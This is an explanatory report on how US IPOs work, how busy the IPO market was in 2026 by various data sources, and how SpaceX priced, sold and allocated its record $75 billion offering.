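# The SpaceX Filing and the 2026 Surge of US Technology and AI IPOs

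## How a company goes public in the United States

An initial public offering (IPO) is the first sale of a company's shares to the public, after which the shares trade on a stock exchange. Until then, the owners are usually the founders, employees and a few professional investors, and they cannot easily sell their shares. The two largest IPOs on record took place in 2026. SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company that had absorbed the AI developer xAI in February, raised $75 billion in June, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, raised more than that in November. Both companies followed much the same procedure as a small biotech firm would. Many of the arguments about their offerings, such as those over what the headline valuations meant and when insiders could sell, depend on details of that procedure.

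Under US law, a company must register any offer or sale of its shares with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, or qualify for an exemption, according to the SEC's *Updated Investor Bulletin*. Start-ups rely on exemptions for years to sell shares privately, mostly to funds and wealthy individuals, but they have to register to sell to the general public.

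### The banks and the draft filing

A company that wants to list hires investment banks as underwriters to manage the offering and sell the shares. The banks also check the company's affairs, help prepare the filings and advise on the price. Charles Schwab, a brokerage firm, says the whole process takes several months. Large offerings need many banks. *SpaceX has filed confidentially for IPO ahead of AI rivals* (Lipschultz and Ludlow, 2026) reported that Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley had senior roles in the SpaceX offering, while other banks took orders by region, such as Barclays in the UK and Macquarie in Australia.

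The banks earn the "gross spread", the difference between what investors pay for the shares and what the company receives. *The Seven Percent Solution* (Chen and Ritter, 2000) found that the spread was exactly 7% in more than 90% of then-recent US offerings that raised $20–80 million. Bankers readily admitted that they avoided competing on fees. The percentage generally falls as offerings get bigger, so 7% is not a good estimate of what a company the size of SpaceX pays. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's own regulator, reviews the underwriting terms of every IPO and can object to pay it finds unfair or unreasonable, according to *IPOs* (2026), a guide to the rules by the law firm King & Spalding.

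To go public, a company drafts a registration statement, normally on Form S-1. Most of it is the prospectus, a document for investors that covers the business, the risks, the planned use of the money and the terms of the offer. It also contains audited accounts for three years, or for two if the company is small or counts as an "emerging growth company", a status companies generally lose when their annual revenue reaches $1.235 billion.

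A company can submit this document to the SEC as a draft before making it public, which is called a confidential filing. At first only emerging growth companies and some foreign companies could do this, but the SEC's *Draft Registration Statement Processing Procedures Expanded* (2017) extended the option to all issuers from July of that year. SpaceX needed that change because its 2025 revenue, $18.67 billion according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out*, was far too high for an emerging growth company.

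A company that submits a draft registration statement for nonpublic review must confirm in a cover letter that it will publish the registration statement and all earlier drafts at least 15 days before any roadshow (the round of sales meetings with investors). If it holds no roadshow, it must publish them at least 15 days before the date it wants the registration to take effect. The SEC kept this rule when it relaxed other parts of the procedure in March 2025, as KPMG's *SEC to spur capital formation with new accommodations* notes. One of the 2025 changes allows a company to leave the underwriters' names out of its first draft. The SEC's review can therefore begin before the company has formally engaged its banks, as Skadden's *SEC Expands Accommodations for Issuers Submitting Draft Registration Statements* (2025) notes in welcoming the change.

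Confidential filing delays disclosure, since the drafts become public if the offering goes ahead. The delay mainly benefits the company, which can correct its accounts in private and can drop the plan without having shown its figures to competitors. Investors get less time to read the filing. SpaceX filed confidentially on 1 April 2026 and publicly on 20 May, seven weeks later. Under the 15-day rule, its roadshow could start on 4 June at the earliest, and its shares began trading on 12 June. The public therefore had 23 days to study the accounts before it could buy the shares on the exchange.

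The SEC's staff review the registration statement for disclosures that conflict with the rules or the accounting standards, and for passages that explain too little. They do not judge whether the shares are a good investment. The staff send comments, and the company revises the document in reply. Once the company has dealt with the comments, the staff declare the registration statement "effective" and the sale can go ahead. The company and those who helped to prepare the document remain responsible for its accuracy. The staff's comment letters become public no sooner than 20 business days after the statement takes effect, when the shares have usually been trading for about a month.

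### Investor meetings, price and allocation

Large investors often hear from a company well before the roadshow, in "testing-the-waters" meetings. Lipschultz and Ludlow reported that SpaceX told prospective investors to expect briefings from its executives in April. The registration statement was not yet public then.

The first public version of that document often omits the number of shares and the price, as SpaceX's did on 20 May. A later amendment adds a price range. During the roadshow, the banks ask investors how many shares they would buy and at what price. These answers make up the order book, which the banks use to recommend a final price, but the company decides.

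Banks have conflicting interests in setting the offer price. A higher price raises more money for the company and increases the banks' fee, which is a percentage of the proceeds. But the banks have to place every share, largely with clients who like a discount and to whom they will want to sell the next offering. On average, those clients get one. *Initial Public Offerings* (Ritter, 2026), a set of tables covering 9,343 US IPOs since 1980, reports an average gain of 19% from the offer price to the first day's close. The median is only 7%, so a minority of very large jumps accounts for much of the average. In 2025 the average gain was 29.3%, although about a quarter of that year's IPOs closed their first day below the offer price.

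Ritter also calculates how much companies forgo, which finance researchers call "money left on the table", by multiplying the first-day gain per share by the number of shares in the offering. In 2025 this was $13.1 billion, compared with the $39 billion that the companies and any selling shareholders raised. The gain went to investors who had received shares at the offer price. It tends to be largest when demand was already visible before the offering was priced. Offerings priced above their original range rose by an average of 50% on the first day, compared with 12% for those priced within it and 3% for those priced below it. This suggests that when demand is strong, banks raise the offer price only part of the way to what investors would pay.

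An allocation at the offer price is therefore valuable, and the banks decide who gets one. Most shares typically go to mutual funds, hedge funds, pension funds, insurers and wealthy clients. With some exceptions, FINRA's rules bar brokers and portfolio managers from buying shares in the offering for themselves. The rules also prohibit "spinning", in which a bank allots shares to the executives of a company whose business it has or hopes to win. Individual investors more often buy on the exchange in the days after the offering, at the market price.

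### The first trade and the lock-up

The banks can support the share price for the first few weeks, and the over-allotment option limits their risk in doing so. The option lets the underwriters buy extra shares at the offer price, usually for 30 days, and FINRA caps it at 15% of the offering. The banks typically begin by selling investors 115 shares for every 100 in the basic offering, which leaves them 15 short. If the price then drops below the offer price, they buy the missing 15 on the exchange, which helps to hold the price up. If the price rises, buying on the exchange would lose them money, so they use the option instead, and the company issues 15 more shares and receives the offer price for them, less the fee. Large offerings therefore have two totals, one with the extra shares and one without. The $75 billion for SpaceX excludes them. SEC staff warn that a price may fall well below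 the offer price once the banks stop supporting it.

On the first day of trading, a company's float, the shares that can trade freely, generally consists only of the shares sold in the IPO. Nearly all other shareholders have signed a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a set time after the IPO, typically 180 days. Banks reduce the supply further by refusing shares in later IPOs to clients who resell immediately. With so few shares available, strong demand can push the price up steeply.

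The lock-up protects new shareholders from an immediate wave of selling. It also delays sales by founders, employees and venture funds, who often wanted the IPO so that they could sell. Existing holders can sell in the IPO itself if the company registers their shares, in which case the money goes to them, not the company. The number of shares they are selling appears on the cover of the prospectus. Most large IPOs, however, consist only of new shares, so early holders have to wait. The price may drop when a lock-up ends and a large block of shares becomes available at once.

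### A worked example

Suppose a company has 100 million shares, all held by founders, staff and early investors. It sells 10 million new shares at $20 each, and the existing shareholders sell none of theirs. Buyers pay $200 million. If the banks take a 5% fee, the company keeps $190 million.

The company now has 110 million shares, and the float is 10 million, or about 9% of them. Market capitalisation is the share price multiplied by the number of shares, so at the offer price it is $2.2 billion. On the first day, one million shares change hands, and the last trade is at $25.

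| | At the $20 offer price | At the $25 first close |
|---|---|---|
| Money from the sale, before fees | $200 million | $200 million |
| Value of the float (10 million shares) | $200 million | $250 million |
| Market capitalisation (110 million shares) | $2.2 billion | $2.75 billion |

Trades worth roughly $25 million have added $550 million to the company's value on paper. The company receives none of this gain, and it raised $50 million less than it would have by selling its shares at $25. The early holders are $500 million richer on paper, but they cannot sell yet, and nobody has offered to buy their 100 million shares at $25. If holders of 20 million of those shares sell when the lock-up ends, the float will triple from 10 million to 30 million shares, and the price may not hold.

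The company's value also depends on which shares are counted. Suppose employees hold options on another 10 million shares. Including those shares makes the company worth $3 billion at $25 a share, before accounting for what employees must pay to exercise the options. Ritter (2025) counts all classes of shares but excludes options in *Initial Public Offerings*, a companion set of tables on the age of companies. He warns that this understates the value of companies such as Facebook, whose employees held many options.

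The proportions in the example are realistic. The companies in Ritter's 2025 sample raised $39 billion and had a combined market value of $442 billion at their first close, so the proceeds were about 9% of the value, compared with about 24% in the 1980s. Headline valuations are now based on much smaller sales relative to company value.

### Reports after listing

A listed company must publish quarterly accounts on Form 10-Q and annual accounts on Form 10-K. These reports provide much of a public market's benefit to investors and account for a large part of its cost to companies. In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies report every six months instead of every quarter. This was still a proposal on 24 November, when Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) described the objections of a group of Wharton professors,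 who think the SEC overstates the benefits and understates the harms.

Two other proposals from that month would affect very large newly listed companies. Dunshee (2026), writing for the law firm Cooley, explains that newly listed companies of any size would have at least five years before the full disclosure requirements applied. During that time, they would not need an auditor to attest to their internal financial controls. They could also use Form S-3, a shorter registration statement, to sell more shares immediately after their IPOs, whereas they must now report to the SEC for 12 months first. This would help companies that expect to raise capital repeatedly.

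### Why companies stay private longer

The number of companies still private eight or more years after their first round of venture capital has quadrupled in a decade, according to Dunshee. Companies are also older when they go public. In Ritter's tables, the median age at IPO rose from 5 years in 1999 to 12 in 2025, and from 4 to 12 for technology companies. But 1999 was the height of the dot-com boom, when very young companies rushed to market. The increase is smaller when measured from the 1980s, when the median was 8 years, to 2001–2025, when it was 11. SpaceX, which Elon Musk founded in 2002, was 24 years old.

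Paul Atkins, the SEC's chair, emphasizes the burden of disclosure as a reason companies stay private, and the 2026 proposals follow from that view. This explanation is plausible for small companies, because lawyers and auditors are a serious expense for them. It explains much less about a company like SpaceX, which could easily afford to comply. SpaceX more likely stayed private because private investors kept funding it. Its acquisition of xAI valued the combined company at $1.25 trillion while it was still private. A company that can raise money on such terms without going public avoids showing its accounts to competitors every three months, and its founders answer to fewer outside shareholders. Its investors can also cash out without an IPO. For some years, most exits have been sales of the whole company to a larger one.

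Companies are waiting longer to go public, which has produced what bankers call a "backlog of unicorns". A unicorn is a private company valued at more than $1 billion, and the backlog consists of those that might have listed by now under the habits of earlier decades. Two well-known unicorns, the payments company Klarna and the design-software company Figma, listed in 2025, and Renaissance Capital, an IPO research firm, credited such companies with driving that year's proceeds. Not all of the backlog will list, because some unicorns will be takeover targets and others will fail. Their valuations come from the latest private funding round, in which a few investors bought a small part of the company, so the arithmetic of the worked example also applies to them, but is based on even fewer trades. Such a company usually goes public because it needs more money than private investors will provide,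 or because early holders and employees who want to sell press it to list.

### The main dates of 2026

- **1 April:** SpaceX files confidentially with the SEC.
- **20 May:** SpaceX publishes its registration statement.
- **1 June:** Anthropic announces that it has filed confidentially.
- **8 June:** OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announces the same.
- **12 June:** SpaceX shares trade for the first time, a debut that *IPO tracker* (2026), an anonymous website, lists under this date.
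- **19 November:** Anthropic shares trade for the first time.
- **2027:** OpenAI's listing is now due in this year.

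## How busy the IPO market was in early 2026

SpaceX filed confidentially on 1 April 2026, the day after the first quarter ended, and accounts of that quarter differed sharply. Wall Street Horizon, a firm that sells calendars of corporate events and belongs to the Canadian exchange operator TMX, counted 127 US IPO filings. TMX's *The 2026 IPO Bottleneck Breaks* (2026) reported that only the last two quarters of 2025 had been busier in the past three years, and attributed the activity to easing interest rates and a large backlog of private unicorns. Renaissance Capital's *US IPO Market 1Q 2026 Quarterly Review* (2026), headed "Volatile Markets Delay the Great IPO Rebound Again", counted 34 completed IPOs, down from 53 a year before.

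### What the 127 filings include

The TMX article does not define a filing. It names five companies from the first-quarter data, and three of them (the payments firms PayPay and PicPay and the retailer Bob's Discount Furniture) had already completed their IPOs by the end of March. In June, *The New-Issue Window Flies Open* (Short, 2026) lowered the first-quarter figure to 125. Christine Short, who writes for Wall Street Horizon, called those 125 "listings", the 78 added since the first quarter "registrations" and the total of 203 "announced IPOs". She then compared the total with the "IPO filings" of earlier years. One of her examples, AIAI Holdings, chose a direct listing, in which existing shares start trading on an exchange without an IPO.

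TMX's product page *Stock & Merger Events* describes the underlying database as a calendar of upcoming and recent IPOs. Interactive Brokers' technical guide *Wall Street Horizon Event Types and Fields via Trader Workstation API* (2022) lists what each record held at the time. The data came from IPOScoop, a website that follows new offerings. A record gave the dates of the filing, the offering and the lock-up expiry, and could mark the offering as priced, postponed or withdrawn. A search for one quarter returned every record with any of these dates in it, so the database could produce several totals for the same quarter.

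Wall Street Horizon's tally must include more than completed offerings. It was above 127 in both the third and fourth quarters of 2025, while the SEC's *Initial Public Offerings (IPOs)* shows 111 and 83 offerings for those quarters. The SEC's staff count an IPO on the date it prices, and their count is already broad because it includes funds, tiny companies and SPACs. A SPAC, or special purpose acquisition company, has no business of its own and lists to buy a private company, which then becomes public without an IPO.

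The tally of 127 very probably includes SPACs. Renaissance Capital's *2026 IPO Market Stats* (2026) counts 72 new filings in 2026 by about the middle of April, all by companies worth at least $50 million. DFIN's *IPO & Public Listing Report* (2026), from a firm that helps companies prepare their SEC documents, counts 45 new SPAC filings in the first quarter, which brings the total to 117. If the 127 left SPACs out, more than 50 companies worth less than $50 million would have had to file in three months. That is hard to believe, because the SEC's count of ordinary IPOs for all of 2025 exceeds Renaissance Capital's by only 24, although IPO counts leave out small companies that file and never list.

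Renaissance Capital, which counts only companies above a minimum size, recorded 72 filings, 5.3% fewer than a year earlier, so its count shows no surge.

Filings are a poor guide to how many companies will list. Short ranks the first half of 2026 third in a decade for filings, behind 2021, with 548, and 2022, with 223. But in all of 2022, companies completed only 133 IPOs in the Americas and raised $9 billion, less than half of what they raised in any of the next three years, according to EY's *How IPO candidates can navigate uncertain and selective markets* (2026), which uses data from Dealogic. Many companies that had prepared to list during the 2021 boom evidently filed and then waited or gave up.

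### Completed offerings

Renaissance Capital counts IPOs and direct listings of companies worth at least $50 million, excluding SPACs, closed-end funds and offerings of units (packages of shares and warrants). It published its review on 25 March, with one offering still to come. Its later *US IPO Market Most Active Law Firms of the 1Q26* (2026) gives a total of 35, with the amount raised still $9.9 billion.

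Among the 13 quarters in its chart, the first quarter of 2026 ranked third by money raised but only eighth by number of IPOs. The two quarters ahead of it by money raised, both in 2025, were also ahead of it in Wall Street Horizon's tally.

The number of IPOs fell because fewer small companies went public. DFIN counted 22 IPOs that raised $100 million or more, 47% more than a year earlier, which implies about 15 in early 2025. Subtracting these figures from Renaissance Capital's totals suggests that smaller IPOs fell from about 38 to 12. Those smaller IPOs had raised little money. The median ordinary IPO in early 2025 raised $10 million, according to SEC data. DFIN called the quarter the most active first quarter for large companies since 2021, so the word "delay" in Renaissance Capital's headline is too pessimistic for large IPOs.

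However, 15 of the 22 large IPOs were below their offer price on 7 April, according to DFIN's price list. The average return was about −2%, or about −15% without the drug developer Veradermics, whose shares had almost quadrupled. Results like these make investors wary of the next offering.

### SPACs and the money raised

The figures that show the steepest growth include SPACs. FTI Consulting's *IPO & SPAC Market Update* (2026) reports that the number of US IPOs rose 78% from a year earlier, while the share that were SPACs rose from 38% to 69%. By these percentages, there were about 55 ordinary IPOs in early 2026 for every 62 a year earlier, a fall of about 11%, while SPACs more than tripled. FTI also writes that ordinary IPOs grew during the quarter, but by its own percentages their number barely differed from that of late 2025.

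DFIN counted 62 SPAC offerings and 30 ordinary IPOs. The SPACs raised $11.1 billion by DFIN's count, or $13.2 billion according to ICR's *April 2026 SPAC Market Update & Outlook* (2026). DFIN leaves out shares sold under the over-allotment option, which probably explains the gap. A SPAC's investors can usually take their money back before it buys anything, so a successful SPAC offering is weak evidence that they want to invest in actual businesses. SPACs also don't quickly turn into listed businesses. Only 10 completed a merger in the quarter, and 223 were still looking for a company to buy when it ended.

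Another widely quoted figure, from the data company LSEG, is $44 billion of IPO proceeds worldwide, up 47%. BNN Bloomberg's *Mega IPOs set to test U.S. market depth despite volatility* (2026), a Reuters report, breaks this down into more than $23 billion for US companies, $13.6 billion for Asia and nearly $7 billion for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. The number of listings worldwide fell 4% to 297.

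US proceeds grew by 91%, but most of the growth again came from SPACs. That percentage implies proceeds of about $12 billion in early 2025, in line with the SEC's total of $11.9 billion for that quarter, of which SPACs raised $3.1 billion. In early 2026, Renaissance Capital's $9.9 billion for ordinary IPOs and ICR's $13.2 billion for SPACs add up to almost exactly LSEG's figure. By Renaissance Capital's count, ordinary IPOs raised only $1.4 billion more than a year earlier, out of a total increase of about $11 billion.

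| Source | What it counts | First quarter of 2026 | A year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Horizon, in TMX and Short | Filings, undefined; very probably with SPACs | 127, later 125 | Not given |
| Renaissance Capital | New filings by companies worth $50 million or more | 72, to about mid-April | About 76 |
| Renaissance Capital | Completed IPOs and direct listings of such companies, no SPACs | 34, later 35; $9.9 billion | 53; $8.5 billion |
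| EY, from Dealogic | Completed IPOs in the Americas | 32 (27 in the US); $11 billion | 63; $9 billion |
| DFIN | Ordinary IPOs raising $100 million or more | 22; about $10 billion | About 15; about $8 billion |
| DFIN | SPAC offerings | 62; $11.1 billion | 20 by the SEC's count |
| FTI Consulting | Completed US IPOs, SPACs included | Up 78% | 38% of them SPACs |
| LSEG, in BNN Bloomberg | US companies' IPO proceeds, evidently with SPACs | Over $23 billion | About $12 billion |
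| LSEG, in BNN Bloomberg | IPOs worldwide | 297; $44 billion | About 309; about $30 billion |

### Did lower interest rates cause the filings?

Lower interest rates can encourage IPOs because they make distant profits worth more today. A profit of $100 in ten years' time is worth about $46 today at a discount rate of 8%, and about $50 at 7.25%. Young companies benefit most because they expect most of their profits far in the future. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, cut its main rate by the same three quarters of a percentage point in late 2025. The example exaggerates the effect of those cuts because the Fed steers an overnight rate, which long-term rates follow only loosely.

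The Federal Reserve (2025) made the last of the cuts on 10 December, lowering its target range to 3.50–3.75%. Three officials dissented, two of whom wanted no cut. It was the third cut in a row, and officials projected only one more in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Fed Cuts Rates With Three Dissents, Projects One Cut in 2026* (2025).

Rates then stopped falling. The Fed held them steady in January and again on 18 March, when it added the Middle East to its list of uncertainties (Federal Reserve, 2026). By then, markets had gone from expecting two cuts in 2026 to expecting less than one, according to the financial news service MNI (2026). Investors put the chance of a rise at about 30%, and yields on US government bonds had gone up since the January meeting, according to the Fed's minutes (Federal Reserve, 2026). In April, three voting officials objected to wording that leaned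 towards further cuts, as Derivative Path's *FOMC Side by Side April 2026* (2026) shows.

The Fed was not cutting rates in the quarter of the 127 filings, but its earlier cuts could still partly explain them, because a company takes months to prepare a filing. One that filed in January had probably decided to do so in the autumn, while the Fed was cutting.

Borrowing costs seem to affect the IPO market, but they cannot explain much of what happened between January and June. IPO proceeds reached a record in the second quarter, when the Fed did not cut rates and the debate had shifted towards raising them. By July three officials were voting for a rise, according to Axios' *Fed leaves rates steady, with internal dissent* (2026). The Fed raised rates in September, and that month companies postponed or withdrew six sizeable offerings. PwC's *US Capital Markets Watch Q3 2026* (2026) lists higher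 rates and bond yields among several reasons.

### Two backlogs

The backlog of unicorns that Wall Street Horizon cites is real, but it also existed in 2023 and 2024, when the firm counted fewer filings. The backlog shows which companies might file, but something else has to explain why they would file in a particular quarter.

Few of the companies that listed in early 2026 were technology unicorns. The others included drug developers, a furniture chain, a baby-food brand and makers of electrical equipment. EY counted 2 technology, media and telecoms companies among the 32 IPOs in the Americas, compared with 47 of 230 in 2025. An article reposted by CryptoRank (2026) reports no venture-backed unicorn that sells software subscriptions among the year's new filers. Even after the record second quarter, Renaissance Capital's *US IPO Market 2Q 2026 Quarterly Review* (2026) described venture-backed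 technology companies as largely absent.

A second, smaller backlog explains the timing better. The federal government shut down for 43 days in the autumn of 2025, and the SEC could not process filings as usual. S&P Global (2026) found that US share offerings of all kinds fell 27% to 86 in October. The government reopened in mid-November, too late for many companies to list before the end of the year. ION Analytics' *March filing slowdown opens elusive stage for 2Q IPO candidates* (2026) reports that these delayed deals supported the strongest start to a year since 2021. Renaissance Capital's monthly counts of completed IPOs are consistent with this, peaking at 16 in February and falling to 8 in March. However, a shutdown only delays offerings and does not increase their total number.

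### The March slowdown

Filings usually pick up in March, when many companies have their audited accounts for the previous year. In March 2026, they fell below the February level. According to Dealogic data cited by ION Analytics, the only other time this had happened since at least 2015 was at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. A high total for the quarter can therefore hide a slowdown toward the end. Wall Street Horizon published its tally in April and wrote that the backlog was clearing "at a record pace".

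The trouble began when software companies' valuations collapsed as investors feared that AI would disrupt the industry. War in the Middle East followed. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) also describe fears about AI weighing on share prices before the war drove up energy prices. Renaissance Capital also blames problems in private credit (loans to companies from investment funds instead of banks) and new turmoil over tariffs.

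The sources disagree about which of these did the most harm. The mobile-advertising company Liftoff and the brokerage Clear Street put off their IPOs. The Daily Upside (2026), a business newsletter, attributes these delays to the war. ION Analytics attributes them, along with delays at the crypto exchange Kraken and the software company Motive, to market volatility and the shift in sentiment after technology shares fell. Shari Mager of KPMG told ION that the fall in software shares had "pushed the market into a wait-and-see mode".

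The pattern across industries favours the second account. A war that unsettled all investors should have held back all kinds of companies, but drug developers continued to list while technology companies postponed their plans to late 2026 or beyond. Ran Ben-Tzur of the law firm Fenwick & West expected life sciences companies to remain active. PayPay listed in March, during the war, and delayed by only one day because of it. The war probably made the timing of every offering riskier, while AI largely determined which companies stayed away. Tariffs and private credit are harder to connect to particular offerings.

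In 2026, investors' hopes for AI encouraged some companies to go public, while their fears about it deterred others. Renaissance Capital observed that investors favoured businesses they considered "AI-resistant", especially suppliers of power equipment. The data centres that AI developers use also need this equipment, so investing in these suppliers was partly a bet on AI.

Companies had reason to file even if they doubted they could list soon, because the SEC's review takes weeks and a company that has finished it can move quickly if the market recovers. One investor told ION that many companies would file in the weeks after March so that they could launch between Easter and the summer. In the second week of April, Renaissance Capital's *US IPO Weekly Recap* (2026) reported that the pipeline was growing, with sizeable new filings. A filing in such a period shows that a company wants to be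 ready to list, so it is weaker evidence of a busy market than a completed IPO.

### The first half of the year

The market recovered within weeks. April had 13 IPOs, close to the ten-year average of 15 for that month, according to Renaissance Capital. The firm counted 48 IPOs in the second quarter, which raised $104.9 billion in total. SpaceX raised $75 billion of that, but the remaining $30 billion or so would still have made it the biggest quarter since 2021. Nine other companies raised at least $1 billion each. The number of sizeable new filings was also the highest for any quarter since 2021, so the surge in filings by large companies that Wall Street Horizon had announced for the first quarter came in the second.

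Sources differ on whether more companies went public than in the first half of 2025. The advisory firm Stout (2026), which includes SPACs in its data, found that 186 IPOs priced by 30 June, 12% more than a year earlier. PwC counts SPACs separately and found that their offerings rose from 66 to 118 (CFO Dive, 2026).

| IPOs in the US | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All, including SPACs (Stout) | About 166 | 186 |
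| SPACs only (PwC, in CFO Dive) | 66 | 118 |
| Companies worth $50 million or more, no SPACs (Renaissance Capital) | 97 | 82 |
| Ordinary IPOs (PwC, in CFO Dive) | 34 | 65 |

SPACs account for all of Stout's 12% increase in IPOs. Subtracting PwC's SPAC counts from Stout's totals leaves about 100 other IPOs in the first half of 2025 and 68 in the first half of 2026. These figures are rough because the two firms use different data, but Renaissance Capital's count also fell.

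PwC's count of ordinary IPOs nearly doubled in the same period, while Renaissance Capital's fell. PwC probably leaves out most small offerings, since it counted barely a third as many IPOs as Renaissance Capital in early 2025. If so, the two trends differ because more large companies went public and fewer small ones did.

The sources agree much more closely on the amount raised. Without SpaceX, proceeds in Stout's data rose from $25.4 billion to $59.2 billion. Renaissance Capital's quarterly figures, which exclude SPACs, show an increase from $15.5 billion to about $40 billion. In Dealogic's data, the total more than doubled to about $70 billion by 2 July, according to ION Analytics' *US IPO markets enter 2H soaring on AI optimism* (2026). Dealogic records SpaceX at $86.2 billion and Stout at $75 billion, a difference that matches a 15% over-allotment.

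The money raised and the number of large offerings began to surge in the second quarter of 2026. A separate SPAC boom began in January. Fewer ordinary companies went public, and the 127 filings are poor evidence of a surge in their number.

By mid-July, companies had raised $141.2 billion in the US since January, just short of the record $142.4 billion for all of 2021, according to Axios' *U.S. IPO market poised to break records* (2026). SpaceX and the Korean memory-chip maker SK Hynix, which added a US listing in July, together raised 72% of the 2026 total.

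## How SpaceX priced and sold its shares

SpaceX raised most of the IPO money in the record second quarter of 2026. On 3 June, the day before its roadshow, its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gave a single expected price of $135 a share for 555,555,555 shares, instead of the usual range. SpaceX sold the shares at that price eight days later. Reuters' *SpaceX sets $135 price for blockbuster IPO, upending Wall Street convention* found few if any precedents for this approach among major US IPOs.

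### What a fixed price changes

A price range lets banks find out how demand varies with price. Suppose a company offers 10 million shares at $18–20. Some investors order 8 million shares at any price, others order 7 million but will pay no more than $20, and a third group orders 10 million at up to $18. The banks know they could sell 25 million shares at $18, 15 million at $20 and only 8 million at $21. They would probably choose $20, since orders at that price exceed the 10 million shares on offer. If orders at $21 had also exceeded 10 million, the banks might have raised the range.

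When banks offer shares at a single price, they learn little beyond how many shares investors want at that price. An investor willing to pay up to $160 for a SpaceX share placed the same kind of order as one willing to pay at most $136.

SpaceX sounded out large investors in testing-the-waters meetings before it set its share price at $135, so Miami Herald's *Elon Musk sets fixed SpaceX IPO share price* goes too far in claiming that the company skipped every step of the usual process. Reuters reported that SpaceX indicated a valuation of about $1.75 trillion, while some investors wanted $1.5 trillion (roughly $115 a share) or less. SpaceX therefore knew that some of them considered $135 too high.

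SpaceX also kept the right to change the price. Its *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors*, which covered individual buyers in Europe, set a maximum of $162, 20% above the expected price. Investors then ordered more than four times the shares on offer, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Is Said to Be More Than Four Times Oversubscribed* (2026), but SpaceX did not change the price or the basic size of the offering.

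The pricing section of the US filing does not explain why SpaceX dropped the range. It lists standard factors, such as market conditions and the value of similar companies, and attributes the price to negotiations with the banks. Outsiders suggested that banks had little to base a range on because few listed companies resemble SpaceX. In *Musk's SpaceX prices record $75 billion IPO at $135 a share*, a Reuters report by Wang, Rick Meckler of the investment firm Cherry Lane Investments pointed to the large portion of the offering meant for individuals, who he thought were "probably a little indifferent to the pricing". With a single price, small investors also know what they will pay, although a published maximum does nearly the same.

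Bargaining power is the more convincing explanation, because large investors did not want to miss the offering and banks wanted the business. A Goldman Sachs client told Reuters that his banker had called allotments a "David Solomon level decision", referring to the bank's chief executive, and had suggested he buy shares after the listing instead.

The fixed price may have cost SpaceX money. Its shares closed nearly 20% higher on their first day, giving buyers of the basic offering a paper gain of about $15 billion, more than the $13.1 billion Ritter calculated for all US IPOs in 2025. Selling at the European maximum of $162 would have raised about $15 billion more, if investors had still wanted all the shares.

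In percentage terms, however, the first-day gain was close to the long-run average of 19%. Companies that set a price range and then price above it have left buyers an average first-day gain of 50%. Ritter told CBS News' *SpaceX shares soar following record-breaking $75 billion IPO* (2026) that the jump was "not a moonshot", although its dollar value could be a record. There is little sign that SpaceX would have captured much more of the gain by using a conventional range.

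### Proceeds and fees

The banks used their over-allotment option in full, and the sale closed on 15 June.

| | Basic offering | With the over-allotment option |
|---|---|---|
| Shares sold | 555,555,555 | 638,888,888 |
| Paid by investors at $135 a share | $75 billion | $86.25 billion |
| Banks' fee | $500 million | $500 million |
| Other expenses, estimated | $55 million | $55 million |
| Left for SpaceX | $74.4 billion | $85.7 billion |

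The option covered 83,333,333 shares and added $11.25 billion, bringing gross proceeds (shares multiplied by price) to $86.25 billion. SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026) gives "gross" proceeds of $85.7 billion, but that is the amount after fees and expenses.

The filing of 3 June left the fee blank, but its other figures imply a fee of between $495 million and $545 million. After the fee and $55 million of expenses, SpaceX expected to keep about $74.4 billion of the $75 billion, or $85.7 billion of the $86.25 billion. Allowing for rounding, only a fee in that range fits both figures. The final prospectus set the fee at $0.90 a share, or $500 million, according to orthogonal.info's *The SpaceX 424B Prospectus Is Free on SEC EDGAR* (2026), a blog post that reproduces terms from the cover.

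This is 0.67% of the basic offering. Banks typically charge 4–7%, and usually more than 1% even on giant IPOs, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Advisor Perspectives (2026). The Chinese internet company Alibaba paid about $300 million, or 1.2%, when it raised $25 billion in 2014. At that rate, SpaceX would have paid $900 million. The closest precedent is the 2010 IPO of the carmaker General Motors, whose banks accepted 0.75%. The US government owned most of the company at the time, and the banks, which had themselves taken bailouts, feared a public backlash if they profited too much.

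SpaceX's banks also charged no fee on the over-allotment shares, which lowered their rate on the whole sale to 0.58%. Outlook Business estimates that they gave up roughly $75 million. Before the sale, Fortune (2026) had estimated that they would earn about $646 million, or roughly 0.75% of the whole sale.

The banks still had good reasons to take part. The $500 million fee pool was one of the largest ever for an IPO, although 23 banks had to share it, with Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley in line for the biggest portions. Many of the banks also do other business with SpaceX. The filing names affiliates of ten underwriters in connection with SpaceX's loans, and Morgan Stanley advised on the purchase of xAI.

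### Who got the shares

Investors ordered more than $350 billion of stock, including more than $250 billion from institutions, according to unnamed sources cited in *SpaceX's Record IPO Is Said to Draw Over $350 Billion in Demand* (Lipschultz, Kniazhevich and Ludlow, 2026). Individuals ordered more than $100 billion, according to Bloomberg (2026).

These totals probably overstate what investors wanted to buy, because anyone who expects to receive only part of an order has a reason to ask for more. Fortune (2026) reported that the brokerage Fidelity let customers request up to a million shares, worth $135 million, without promising them any.

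SpaceX had planned to reserve as much as 30% of the offering for individual investors, compared with the 5–10% they typically receive in large listings, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX IPO Retail Allocation*. Americans could order through five online brokers at the same price as institutions. Charles Schwab required at least $100,000 in a customer's account. Fidelity cut its minimum from $500,000 to $2,000, and Robinhood, SoFi and E*Trade had none.

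The final share for individuals was smaller, at about 20%, or $15 billion of the basic offering. The reduction suggests strong institutional demand, according to *SpaceX cuts retail IPO allocation to low 20% range, source says*, a report published just before trading began. The report's retail figure includes clients of private banks, so part of the 20% went to wealthy people.

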